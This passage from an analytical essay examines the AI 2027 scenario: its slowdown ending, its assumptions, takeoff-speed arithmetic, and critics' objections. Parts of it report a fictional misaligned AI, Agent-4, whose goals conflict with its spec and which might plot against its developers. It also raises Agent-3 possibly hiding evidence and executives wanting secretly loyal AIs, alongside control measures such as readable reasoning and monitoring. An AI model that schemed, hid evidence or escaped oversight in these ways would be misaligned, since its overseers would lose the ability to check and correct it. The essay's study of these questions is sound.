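The researchers can now pursue dozens of approaches and argue over each. Most of the resources go to making the AIs reason in English, without training them to make that reasoning look nice. The resulting model, Safer-1, speeds up AI research 20 times, compared with the 70 times Agent-4 had reached. It is still misaligned, because OpenBrain trained it much as it had trained Agent-4, but people can generally tell what it is thinking and would notice if it were plotting against them. This approach slows OpenBrain enough that DeepCent has caught up by December.

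Even this team depends on the AIs to do all the coding and most of the intellectual work, which would take hundreds of top human researchers many years. OpenBrain even uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, believing it can keep Agent-4 under control. This is hard to reconcile with the decision to shut Agent-4 down.

People remain important because they don't fully trust the AIs. They read the experiment reports and the safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe to use), argue, and try to work out what to do next. By January 2028, hundreds more alignment researchers have joined. The researchers study what Safer-1 thinks and find a way to train its successor, Safer-2, to have the right goals.

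The staff soon stop understanding the models. Safer-3 is too advanced for people to read, so the staff rely on Safer-2 to check it. By April 2028 they have Safer-4, which is vastly smarter than the best humans in every field, and AIs have written most of the tests and arguments for its safety. Some of the alignment team beg for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind. The technical staff sit at their screens while the AIs tutor them, but they learn far too slowly to catch up.

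At that point, these employees understand the research only slightly better than their counterparts in the race ending. They are better off because the last model they could read for themselves had the right goals and helped check the next one.

The slowdown doesn't give ordinary staff much power either. The Oversight Committee grows to include five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, among them the President, and it must approve every change to the Spec. Some of its members fantasize about making the AIs secretly loyal to themselves. They hold back partly because they would have to deceive the alignment team, which has no vote but could find hidden loyalties in the models' readable reasoning.

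### What the portrayal assumes

Some of the assumptions behind this account are about the technology:

- AIs produce research faster than people can check it, and no one finds a cheap and reliable way to check.
- By the time the AIs automate research, they reason in neuralese or in some other form that people can't follow.
- Training that rewards impressive results gives Agent-4 goals that conflict with the Spec. The AI Futures Project is unsure about this, and thinks it quite plausible that such a model would care about people to some extent.
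- The tools for inspecting models are good enough to raise suspicion in September but not to settle the question. With better tools, the safety team might have had proof. With worse ones, it might have had nothing to put in a memo.
- Agent-3 isn't hostile and passes on what it finds about Agent-4. If it had been hiding evidence too, the staff would have had little warning.

Others are about how people behave:

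- OpenBrain's leaders carry on unless someone proves that a model is dangerous.
- They come to trust the AIs because of good advice on short-term decisions, and give them control of security and daily operations before anyone has verified their goals.
- They keep only about ten alignment specialists in the silo and bring in outsiders only after a public scandal.
- They think a two-month lead is too valuable to spend on an investigation. The size of the lead depends on the competition, but what to do with it is their choice.
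- Worried employees write memos and brief the committee, and one goes to the press, but they never organize to stop the work.

The slowdown ending needs further assumptions, and the AI Futures Project admits that the technical ones are optimistic. A model that reasons in plain English has to be good enough to keep OpenBrain in the race, and the alignment team has to find a way to give that model's successor the right goals within about three months of the vote. The assumptions about people are also optimistic, since the project says the ending relies partly on luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles". It leaves open whether the committee ever gives up control of the AIs.

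## The authors' case that people would fall behind

OpenBrain's staff fall behind in AI 2027 because the AIs speed up research faster than people can learn to follow it. *Takeoff Forecast*, the supplement by Kokotajlo and Lifland, contains most of the argument that this could really happen. The AI Futures Project has since published a thought experiment and a more detailed mathematical model.

AI companies find better algorithms by having ideas, writing code and running experiments. Once an AI can do part of this work as well as a person, a company can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and the copies help build an AI that can do more of the work. A company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, whereas a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity. Research could therefore speed up enormously inside existing datacenters. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From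 AI 2027*, Alexander pictures the result as a datacenter full of superintelligences in an otherwise unchanged world.

People would fall behind for good only if AIs kept improving past the human level. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no reason they would stop there. The best researchers at leading companies seem to be several times better than typical ones at choosing experiments, with no sign that ability levels off near the top. They guess that an AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than the best people, but they compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea and wonders how deep it gets miles from shore. Even if that number is wrong, the argument about the staff holds as long as the ceiling is well above the human range.

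### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the path into four milestones. A company has a superhuman coder when it can use 5 percent of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's top coder. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all the intellectual work of AI research, compared with the best human researcher.

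A superintelligent AI researcher is much better than the best human researcher. If the best human were 3 times as good as the median one, this AI would be 9 times as good as the best human. Artificial superintelligence is that far ahead of the best humans in every kind of thinking.

For each step, they estimate how long human researchers would need to complete it without help from AI and without more compute. They then divide that time by the speedup that AI provides:

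| Step | Human-only time (median) | AI R&D progress multiplier, start to end | Forecast time with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

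Dividing 19 years by 25 gives 0.76 years. The forecast is shorter because the multiplier rises during the step. If the human-only time is H and the multiplier rises from a to b by a constant percentage for each unit of progress, the step takes

H/a × (1 − a/b) / ln(b/a)

years. For the middle row, that is 0.76 × 0.9 / 2.3, or about 0.3 years. The same formula gives 0.16 years for the last row. It gives 0.4 for the first, which the 15 percent chance of no delay brings down to about 0.3. Altogether, 118 years of human research would take the AIs around nine months. The full simulation, which allows for uncertainty in the human-only times, has a median of about a year.

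The human-only times are the weakest part of this. For the 4 years, Kokotajlo and Lifland consider several ways in which a superhuman coder might fall short as a researcher:

- It might not fall short at all (15 percent), since people are bad at guessing which skills machines will find hard.
- New training exercises might be enough (25 percent), which would take people about 2 years.
- The exercises might need so much compute that the algorithms would have to become more efficient first (30 percent), which would take about 5 years.
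- The missing skill might require a scientific discovery, such as a way to learn from much less data (30 percent), which would also take about 5 years.

The authors extrapolate the 19 years from an assumption that it takes 10 years of human research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and 5 more to match the best. Crossing that gap means increasing total research effort by half, from 10 years to 15. The next gap is twice as large, so the total has to grow by half twice, from 15 years to about 34, which takes another 19 years. If matching the best researcher took 10 more years instead of 5, the same calculation would give 60 years.

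Lifland told AXRP that the method's biggest weakness is that it is hard to know how to ask anyone about human-only years. The estimates are also very uncertain. The 80 percent range for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million, so even if the superhuman coder arrives on schedule, superintelligence could arrive in June 2027 or after 2100.

Most of that uncertainty matters less for the staff, because OpenBrain no longer needs human researchers once it has a superhuman AI researcher, which is only one step after the superhuman coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this step takes between no time and about a year. They also asked four professional forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, who gave a combined median of 0.55 years, with a range of up to 2.1 years. A reader can therefore doubt the forecast of superintelligence and still expect AI to outclass the researchers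 fairly soon after it outclasses the coders.

### Why so many AIs give such a modest speedup

In the scenario, the copies of Agent-3 do the work of 1.5 million top human coders in March 2027, but OpenBrain's algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI because experiments take time to run.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that coding itself would go about 100 times faster. Suppose coding took up half of a research project and nothing else changed. A 100-day project would then take 50.5 days, so even this enormous speedup would not quite double the pace. (Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.) To get from there to their estimate of 5, which became 4 in the story, they consider how nearly free coding could help a company get more out of its compute:

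- It could give all its compute to the most important project for a while (1.5 to 3 times faster). Today a team that got all the chips instead of a fifth of them might go only 1.5 times faster, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code.
- It could redesign projects to use smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times).
- It could catch bugs beforehand and stop experiments as soon as the result was clear (1.2 to 2 times).
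- It could test more things in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5 times).
- It might lose some speed because copies of one AI share the same blind spots (0.8 to 1 times).

These combine to 5.8, which they round down to 5. Each factor is plausible, but all are guesses, and small errors multiply. The same approach gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they rejected as too high. That result is a reason to be wary of the 5 too, and they acknowledge that it points toward a lower number.

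They reply to people who cite Amdahl's law that a company can also choose better experiments. If each experiment teaches researchers three times as much, progress triples even if the experiments take as long as before. This reply is good but applies much more to research taste than to coding. It explains why the multiplier stays low while people still choose the experiments and could go far beyond 5 once AIs surpass the best human researchers.

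Growth in compute supplies half of normal progress and continues at its usual rate, so a research multiplier of m makes overall progress (m + 1)/2 times as fast. In June, when the multiplier is 10, that is 5.5 times. The lower overall figure does little to help the staff keep up, because the research they have to follow is still moving 10 times as fast as normal.

### What research would lose without people

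The AI Futures Project writes that most people at OpenBrain can't usefully contribute by June 2027, but also that research would slow by 50 percent without them. If the multiplier were 10 with people, it would be 5 with the AIs alone, so people would seem to account for half the project's speed even though most of them can't usefully contribute.

Both statements can be true if nearly all of the human contribution comes from a few people. In a small survey by Kokotajlo and Lifland, researchers guessed that differences in research taste alone would make a company staffed by its best researchers 3.25 times as fast as one staffed by its median researchers. If the best people at OpenBrain chose experiments that were on average twice as valuable as the ones the AIs would choose, removing those people would halve the pace, even if no other employee contributed anything. Some employees do harm by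 micromanaging, so the best researchers may add slightly more than the 50 percent figure suggests.

"Half the speed" is a slightly misleading way to divide the credit. People alone would have a multiplier of 1, the AIs alone would have 5, and together they have 10. The remaining 4 comes from combining them, since good human judgment is much more valuable when it directs a huge workforce. Removing the people would lower the multiplier by 5, while removing the AIs would lower it by 9. Because compute keeps growing either way, losing the people would reduce overall progress from 5.5 times normal to 3, or by about 45 percent.

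The best researchers are therefore more valuable in June than they have ever been. A few years earlier, OpenBrain's whole staff produced a year of algorithmic progress in a year, and now a few people add five years' worth in the same time. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with the story, in which the AIs have usually already tested the researchers' ideas. The researchers' few remaining good ideas and their high-level feedback would have to be worth a great deal.

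The AI Futures Project gives no calculation for the 50 percent and doesn't say how many people account for it. If the figure is roughly right, OpenBrain has a strong reason to listen to its best researchers in June. That reason is mostly gone by September, when each copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human.

### Slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approached the speedup from the opposite direction in May 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote most of the post. It asks how badly an AI company would do with fewer, slower and less talented employees, and compares three imaginary companies:

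| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | No one above the median | A normal mix | All world-class |
| Total compute | The same | The same | The same |

NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company, and AutomatedCorp stands for the same company with 200,000 AI researchers working 50 times faster than people. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The change from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the change from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should speed up research at least 10 times, and his best guess is about 20 times.

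The thought experiment is effective against the view that only compute matters. Anyone who thinks 200,000 fast, brilliant researchers would barely help should also think that SlowCorp would barely suffer, or explain what is special about the labor companies happen to have now. Greenblatt imagines aliens who think 50 times slower than people and have no researchers better than the human median. They could use the same objection to argue that a human company would hardly outperform theirs.

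But it can't establish the size of the speedup, since the tenfold figure is an intuition. A loss of labor might also hurt more than a gain would help, just as a farmer would lose most of the wheat with a hundredth of the usual water but gain little with a hundred times as much. Greenblatt doubts that research works this way, because the field has increased its use of compute more than 10-million-fold since 2012 without either labor or compute becoming a bottleneck.

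He accepts that cutting a year to a week would probably hurt more than stretching it to 50 years would help, because people need time to get started on anything. SlowCorp also loses its best researchers, who matter more than the rest, while AutomatedCorp mainly gains more people like them. He allows for the difficulty of coordinating more workers by making SlowCorp's workforce only 5 times smaller but AutomatedCorp's 50 times larger. The first two differences make 10 look less like a firm minimum.

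The comparison isn't independent of AI 2027 either, because Greenblatt and Lifland took the number of copies and their speed mostly from there. But Greenblatt's best guess is a multiplier of 20, well below the 50 that AI 2027 gives for 300,000 copies of Agent-4 running at the same speed. A company moving 20 times faster would still make a year of algorithmic progress in under three weeks, far too fast for its staff to follow in detail.

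### Asking researchers

Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the team also surveyed AI researchers on how much faster their research would go if they had many AIs to help but no more compute. The researchers "mostly said somewhat faster". Even small speedups could compound if each one helped to produce the next. The supplement draws on several surveys and polls, not all of which cover this question.

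Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best researcher instead of its median one. The median of eight answers was 6.25 times, while Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4. The figure of 3.25 for research taste comes from the same survey.

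They also used informal polls about compute. In one, six AI safety researchers thought they would work at 60 percent of their normal speed with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the estimate to 40 percent because researchers at leading companies probably depend more on compute.

The question closest to Alexander's comes from *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, an interview study by the research nonprofit Forethought. Five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that thought 30 times faster. They estimated that AI progress would go 1.5 to 20 times faster, with an average of about 5. They expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck, but thought the AIs could learn much more from the same compute.

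Kokotajlo and Lifland turned these answers into a multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher in two ways:

- From the polls, they estimated that a workforce going 30 times faster with the same compute would make progress 7 times faster. They multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best, then roughly halved the result for shared blind spots. This gave 26.
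- From the interviews, they took the average of 5 and doubled it, because the question covered all AI progress and not only algorithms. They then multiplied by 2.5 for quality. This gave 24.

The agreement between the two calculations is less impressive than it looks, because both use the same figure of 2.5, which comes from the authors' survey of eight friends. The interviewees were also inconsistent, since their estimates for the individual ways AIs could speed up research typically multiplied to 14, not 5.

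The answers show that some people who do this work expect more and faster labor to help considerably, even with the same compute, though it is unclear how well anyone can imagine working with thousands of AI colleagues. The interviewees' unadjusted answer may still be enough to support the claim that the staff would fall behind. If overall progress went 5 times faster, the company would make a normal year's progress about every ten weeks, and many employees would struggle to keep up.

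### The Automated Coder and research taste

The AI Futures Project's newer milestones concern whether a company could do without its staff. One is the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would choose to keep over its human software engineers.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an Automated Coder more exactly. An AI qualifies if a present-day company could dismiss all its human coders, run the AI on at most 5 percent of its compute, and still go as fast as it would with those coders and no AI. The AI doesn't need to be 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous, as a superhuman coder does.

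Lifland told AXRP that people would still be useful after this point, even though the company could replace them all. But the engineers' jobs would already have changed a great deal, because an AI can replace all the coders only when it can handle the tasks it is worst at, and by then it would be far better than people at most of the others. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that AI would be making coding about 20 times faster by that point. The full model's figure is 32. Both estimates are for coding alone.

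The AI Futures Project divides its model into three stages. In the first, AIs automate coding. In the second, they acquire the research taste of the best human researcher, becoming superhuman AI researchers and making "all human researchers obsolete". The third covers how quickly the AIs improve themselves after that. The model's date for the Automated Coder depends heavily on how the length of tasks AIs can complete will grow. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, criticizes this dependence because changing one assumption could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

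Research taste matters much more than coding in this model. Lifland told AXRP that unlimited coding labor would make research only about 15 times faster if research taste stayed as it is today, because the company would run out of compute for experiments. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so compute doesn't limit the gains in the same way. In the model, an AI with 5 times better taste gets 5 times as much out of the same compute.

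Improvements in taste could also compound. Better algorithms produce AIs with better taste, which then find more algorithms, but good ideas also become harder to find. The model represents the first effect with M, which measures how much each tenfold improvement in algorithms raises research effort (the number of experiments, adjusted for how well the AIs choose them). It represents the second with β, which measures how much accumulated effort the next tenfold improvement requires. If M is larger than β, each doubling of research speed comes sooner than the last, even without more compute or better coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

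With Lifland's median settings, M is 0.248 and β is 0.315. A tenfold improvement in algorithms would make research effort about 1.8 times as large (10 to the power 0.248), but the next tenfold improvement would require about 2.1 times as much accumulated effort. Each doubling would take about 1.2 times as long as the one before (2^(β/M − 1)), compared with about 0.7 times as long in the AI 2027 supplement. The newer model's median case therefore doesn't produce an explosion from taste alone, though growing compute and better coding still speed up progress. Doublings do get faster in 38 percent of its simulations, and in 17 percent they speed up at least as much as in the supplement.

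Other researchers view the general idea more favorably. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that the effort needed to improve AI software is probably growing more slowly than the software is improving, so progress could accelerate even with fixed compute. It also warns that months-long training runs and limited compute for experiments would slow this down.

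The newer model makes it less certain that the staff's judgment will matter for only a few more months. How long it matters depends largely on how quickly AIs acquire research taste. The AI Futures Project estimates this from how quickly AIs have moved through the human range of ability in other fields, and from surveys of how much better top researchers are than typical ones. Lifland told AXRP that essentially no one had publicly studied how fast AIs' research taste itself improves.

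## Objections that people would stay necessary for longer

In AI 2027, most of OpenBrain's employees have nothing useful to add by June 2027, three months after AIs take over the coding. Many critics think this happens too early or would never happen so completely. Some of their objections imply a delay of a few years, while others imply that people would keep directing the research for decades.

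### The June 2027 passage

In *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'*, a software developer who reviewed the scenario scene by scene soon after it came out found most of it realistic but would place the June scene "decades later". In that scene, OpenBrain's AIs do everything an employee does and rival a small research organization, though a few months earlier they were only giving people useful output. The developer thinks this would require earlier AIs that had made the company at least three times as productive, and objects that AI 2027 gives a figure of only 1.5.

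That last part is a misreading, because the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and has already reached 3 by January 2027. The developer's better point is that companies can train a model to imitate people because people have left so many examples of their work, but there are far fewer examples of whole organizations to train on, and none of superhuman work.

A commenter replied that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, wasn't just a faster version of him. This shows that an AI can surpass the people it learned from, but AlphaGo could practice against itself because the rules of Go determine who won. A company would need a similarly easy way to tell good research from bad. Another commenter asked why the delay should be decades rather than years or centuries. The original post gives no argument for the length.

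The developer also thinks that AIs "slightly smarter" than people and much faster are quite likely, and doubts only vastly smarter ones. That is a large concession, since OpenBrain's researchers fall behind in June largely because the AIs have already tested their ideas. An AI no smarter than the researchers could do that if it were fast enough.

Other readers think people last too long in the story. In the LessWrong discussion *AGI probably not 2027*, about an August 2025 critique by SE Gyges, one reader wrote that humans stay useful for far too long after AIs automate programming. Gyges also found the order of events baffling, and asked why the best coders in the world would need worse coders to manage them in March, and why a "superhuman AI researcher" arrives in September if the researchers already had nothing to do in June. The scenario's explanation is that Agent-3 is superhuman only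 at coding, and a few people still choose experiments better than the AIs do until Agent-4 arrives. One of the scenario's authors told the LessWrong reader that the points seemed reasonable, without agreeing to them.

### Waiting for experiments

Thinking faster doesn't give researchers more chips for experiments. In September, the copies of Agent-4 do about 5,000 times as much thinking as OpenBrain's 3,000 employees could. If the company had the same compute for experiments as before, it would have about 1/5,000 as much for each hour of thought. OpenBrain has more compute by then, but nowhere near 5,000 times more, so its AIs would spend most of their time planning, arguing and working on very small tests.

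Some critics think the whole feedback loop would fail. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal (2025) is confident that a software-only singularity won't work, meaning that AIs couldn't improve themselves explosively through better algorithms alone. titotal doesn't argue for this prediction there.

Kokotajlo and Lifland already address this in their calculation, where they assume that most of the extra thinking is wasted and that the rest helps by improving the choice of experiments. SE Gyges makes the opposite complaint, finding it absurd that the equivalent of 1.5 million of the world's best coders would only quadruple the pace.

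The compute limit would help people follow the research, because results could arrive only as fast as the chips produced them, but it wouldn't by itself keep people necessary. When experiments are scarce, the best judge of which ones to run becomes more valuable. If that judge is an AI, the company has a reason to keep people from wasting chips on their own ideas. The objection therefore depends on another one, that AIs will be slow to acquire research taste.

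### Whether training can produce taste

One LessWrong commenter found the scenario surprisingly easy to accept up to January 2027, apart from some doubts about how much money and research speed the early models would bring. In that month, Agent-2 has the research taste of a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist. OpenBrain trains it on synthetic data, recordings of people doing long tasks, and a growing collection of games, coding problems and research problems. The commenter predicted that a system trained this way wouldn't have the skills the scenario gives Agent-2, though AI companies might still be on course to automate their research by some other route.

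SE Gyges also objected to measuring taste in percentiles. People can often agree on who has good taste, but percentiles make it look like height, which can be plotted and extrapolated. SE Gyges thought that by early 2027 a model might come close to the best human experts at designing and running experiments, but that it was unlikely to have particularly good taste. SE Gyges also argued that no one could know what it would take for a model to work for long periods without close supervision, because no one had yet achieved it.

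These are forecasts with a date attached, although a fair test of the commenter's would need a model trained roughly as Agent-2 is.

The closest thing to a reply is in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's July 2025 response to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that self-driving cars took more than two decades of slow, careful learning on real roads. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. It argues that AIs take longer because they learn less from each example, and that this may change.

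The same argument applies to taste. A scientist develops it from a modest number of projects, so slow feedback wouldn't prevent an AI that learned as efficiently from developing it too. But this shows only that AIs could acquire taste at some point, and the staff's fate in the scenario depends on AIs acquiring it within months. Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves said that it might take a scientific discovery.

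### Faster code, slower research

According to SE Gyges, the hard part of research is defining the task, and AI companies already have plenty of good engineers to write the code. The developer who doubted the June scene had seen the same thing in ordinary software work, where people can already write features quickly and the hard part is knowing which ones to write. The developer also asked why AI would make OpenBrain 1.5 times as productive in early 2026 rather than 1.1 times, which would mean making a year's algorithmic progress in eight months rather than about eleven.

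Another LessWrong commenter guessed that algorithmic progress would be about 25 percent faster at that point, not 50, and that AI was adding about 5 percent in April 2025, not the 13 in AI 2027. The commenter still thought 50 percent was "not totally crazy". Real companies could check these numbers, at least roughly. SE Gyges also offered to bet any amount that OpenAI's coding assistants wouldn't make its research 50 percent faster than its competitors' in early 2026, but AI 2027's 50 percent compares OpenBrain with the same company without AI, not with its competitors.

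The authors accept the distinction between coding and research, which is why a hundredfold speedup in coding becomes a multiplier of only 4 or 5. The dispute is over the size of the effect. The distinction also affects how much tests of coding ability can show about research. A commenter on titotal's critique wrote that METR's software tasks are well specified, with tests practically written already, and that other work, such as forecasting or graphic design, would give drastically different curves. Another replied that if AIs beat people at long tasks of many different kinds and research still wasn't automated, something strange would have to be going on.

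### The curve behind the dates

The scenario's date for the superhuman coder came with a forecast by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, and titotal spent most of a very long post criticizing it in detail. The forecast starts from METR's measurements of time horizon. An AI with an 80 percent time horizon of one hour succeeds 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a month and a half, and Lifland thought it would need ten years.

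Each of them gave about 40 percent to an exponential curve, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and about 40 percent to a superexponential one, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. If the horizon starts at H₀, the first doubling takes time T and each later one shrinks by a fraction α, then after time t the horizon is

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

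With their central values of 15 minutes, 4.5 months and 0.1, the formula becomes 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6), where t is in months. As t approaches 45, the bracket shrinks to zero and the time horizon becomes infinite. After that, the formula is meaningless. When titotal used it to calculate the time horizon in 2030, the result was the complex number −2542 − 11372i.

The curve reaches infinity at time T/α, which doesn't depend on H₀. If AIs in 2025 had a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, they would need 36 extra doublings. Those would take 44 months, and all the remaining doublings up to infinity would take about one more month. A Reddit user tried this starting point in the actual simulation. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035, presumably because the starting point did affect the runs with other curves. So in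 the superexponential case, how good AIs were at the start hardly mattered. The result depended on the doubling time, which the forecasters estimated partly from recent trends, and on the 10 percent reduction in that time with each doubling, which they more or less picked.

METR had only 11 data points, too few to choose between curves. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal fits two curves to the data about equally well. One predicts an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other predicts a time horizon of a few months.

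The criticism most relevant to the staff concerns how much AI helps them. The model assumed that AI was speeding up research in every run, so even the "exponential" runs were superexponential in practice. Extended backward in time, this assumption implied that AI progress was already about 66 percent faster than in 2022. Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 percent faster.

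The forecasters preferred a second method, which started from the date when AIs would match the best people on RE-Bench and added time for the skills they would still lack. Without the assumed speedups, Lifland's median date under that method was four years later. The write-up showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the simulation never used it and instead ran on dates that Lifland and Jurkovic had entered themselves.

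Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and they paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had shared widely didn't represent a typical run of the model, dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve, and accepted that RE-Bench might not belong in the model. They also promised to explain that the "exponential" case accelerates and that they had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgment. Lifland acknowledged that the model's many free parameters were a reason to distrust the forecast.

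Lifland defended the accelerating curve, arguing that very long tasks require few new skills, so going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. titotal answered that the curve would take AIs from 1,000-year to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks, too little time for new chips, data or people to make a difference. Lifland also argued that even someone who ruled out this kind of acceleration, but accepted the rest of the model, should give superhuman coders more than a 10 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

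Before titotal's post appeared, Lifland had put a revised model online. Its two methods gave medians of 2029 and 2030, and a 25 to 40 percent chance by the end of 2027. The model allowed for uncertainty about the 10 percent, which titotal welcomed, but most of the objections still applied. Lifland first wrote that the critique wouldn't move the team's overall median much, then edited this to say that it plausibly would.

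Other commentators mostly agreed with titotal about the curve. *The practical value of flawed models* describes setting the curve's probability to about zero in earlier experiments with the code, because it looked suspicious. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* is more sympathetic to the forecasters and finds that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

I think titotal is right that the model was closer to an organized set of guesses than to an extrapolation, and METR later made a similar complaint about the model's successor. But this casts more doubt on when the June scene would happen than on whether it would. Although titotal declined to offer a rival forecast and endorses none of the six curves in the post, most of them reach a superhuman coder within about ten years. The critique doesn't cover what OpenBrain's researchers would do afterward.

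### Reorganizing around the agents

The developer also attributes slow progress to how companies are organized. Companies get stuck on relationships and process, which better tools don't change. For OpenBrain to get a 50 percent speedup from its agents in early 2026, its employees would have had to adapt their whole schedule of work and releases faster than anyone else in the industry, while the company was hiring quickly.

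Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners saw little benefit from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them.

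The AI Futures Project replies that this matters least at an AI company, because it faces little regulation, its staff are unusually good at using AI, and nothing in particular stops them from adopting the newest model at once. This is a convincing argument that the staff would have access to new models, but the factory owners also had access to new technology. They needed years of trial and error to find out how to arrange the work, and engineers who all use the latest agents might still have to wait for one another's reviews and approvals.

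The length of this delay depends on when the AIs start organizing themselves. They do so by June 2027, and the human organization then no longer sets the pace, as the developer acknowledges. The objection therefore applies mainly to 2026 and early 2027, when people still run the process. If it is right, those stages could take considerably longer. The experience of real companies could support or weaken this claim too.

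### Supervision as the new job

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will keep working because the work will change. They expect that as AIs take over more tasks, a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling AIs and specifying what they should do. Something similar happened in factories, where most people once worked with their hands and many now monitor machines, program robots and check quality.

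Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI should be compared with people who have AI, rather than with unaided people as is usual, because people have always become more capable by using tools. They think few real tasks are like chess, where a human partner can do little better than defer to the machine. Where speed is essential, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic system for the fast part and keep control of the whole.

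The supervisors would not have to read everything, either. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a person who must approve every action will either approve them without checking or lose out to a less careful competitor. They recommend audits, monitoring that alerts a person when something looks wrong, automatic cutoffs, strict limits on access, and simpler, more reliable AIs that monitor the capable ones. Specifying a task also takes work, as it does when a company outsources a software project. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep people in control because badly controlled AI would make too many expensive mistakes.

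In his slides *AI Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds the example of radiologists. No one seems to have identified an ability at which radiologists outperform AI, and he suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks.

From January 2027, OpenBrain's researchers have the job that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Most of them have it for about five months, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to be the normal form of work in a world with advanced AI.

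Narayanan and Kapoor's case is much stronger for hospitals and courts than for an AI company. They say their main argument would hold even if AI research sped up without limit, because the benefits and risks come from using AI in the world, where institutions change slowly. That is compatible with most people keeping their jobs while OpenBrain's researchers lose theirs. Their examples also suggest that AI learns fastest where it can practice without much risk or expense. A failed experiment in a datacenter wastes compute but doesn't injure anyone, as a self-driving car's mistake can.

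"AI as Normal Technology" gives some reasons why AI research itself might stay slow. It says the field crowds around popular ideas and neglected neural networks for decades. It also cites a study of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. If this is true of research in general, hundreds of thousands of AI systems doing research might produce many small improvements and few new directions, and people who could recognize an unfashionable idea would remain valuable. The AI Futures Project accepts this as a possible risk but sees no sign of it in the field's pace so far.

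The AI Futures Project also still thinks that abilities don't stop near the human level, since exceptional people keep surpassing the previous best. It values the kind of control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but mainly for the early period when AIs are close to human ability. The project agrees with their prediction that AI's role in research will grow gradually, without a sudden moment of takeoff, but gradual growth can still add up to a very large change.

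In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that this answer mostly missed their point. They said they had never meant that human biology sets the limit, since better tools improve people's performance too, and that AIs improving their own design still wouldn't remove outside obstacles. But they also said that AI researchers were nowhere close to a self-improving system, with many more unsolved problems than they had realized. That claim matters more for OpenBrain's staff, because unsolved research problems might give its researchers work to do, while an outside obstacle such as a chip shortage would only slow the company down.

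Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions are testable. Neither is about AI research, but if either clearly failed, it would weaken their view that chess is a rare exception. Gradual progress would not show which side is right, because both sides expect it. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article from November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen describe progress as continuous, with a rapid acceleration around the time AIs automate AI research.

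### The investor pitch

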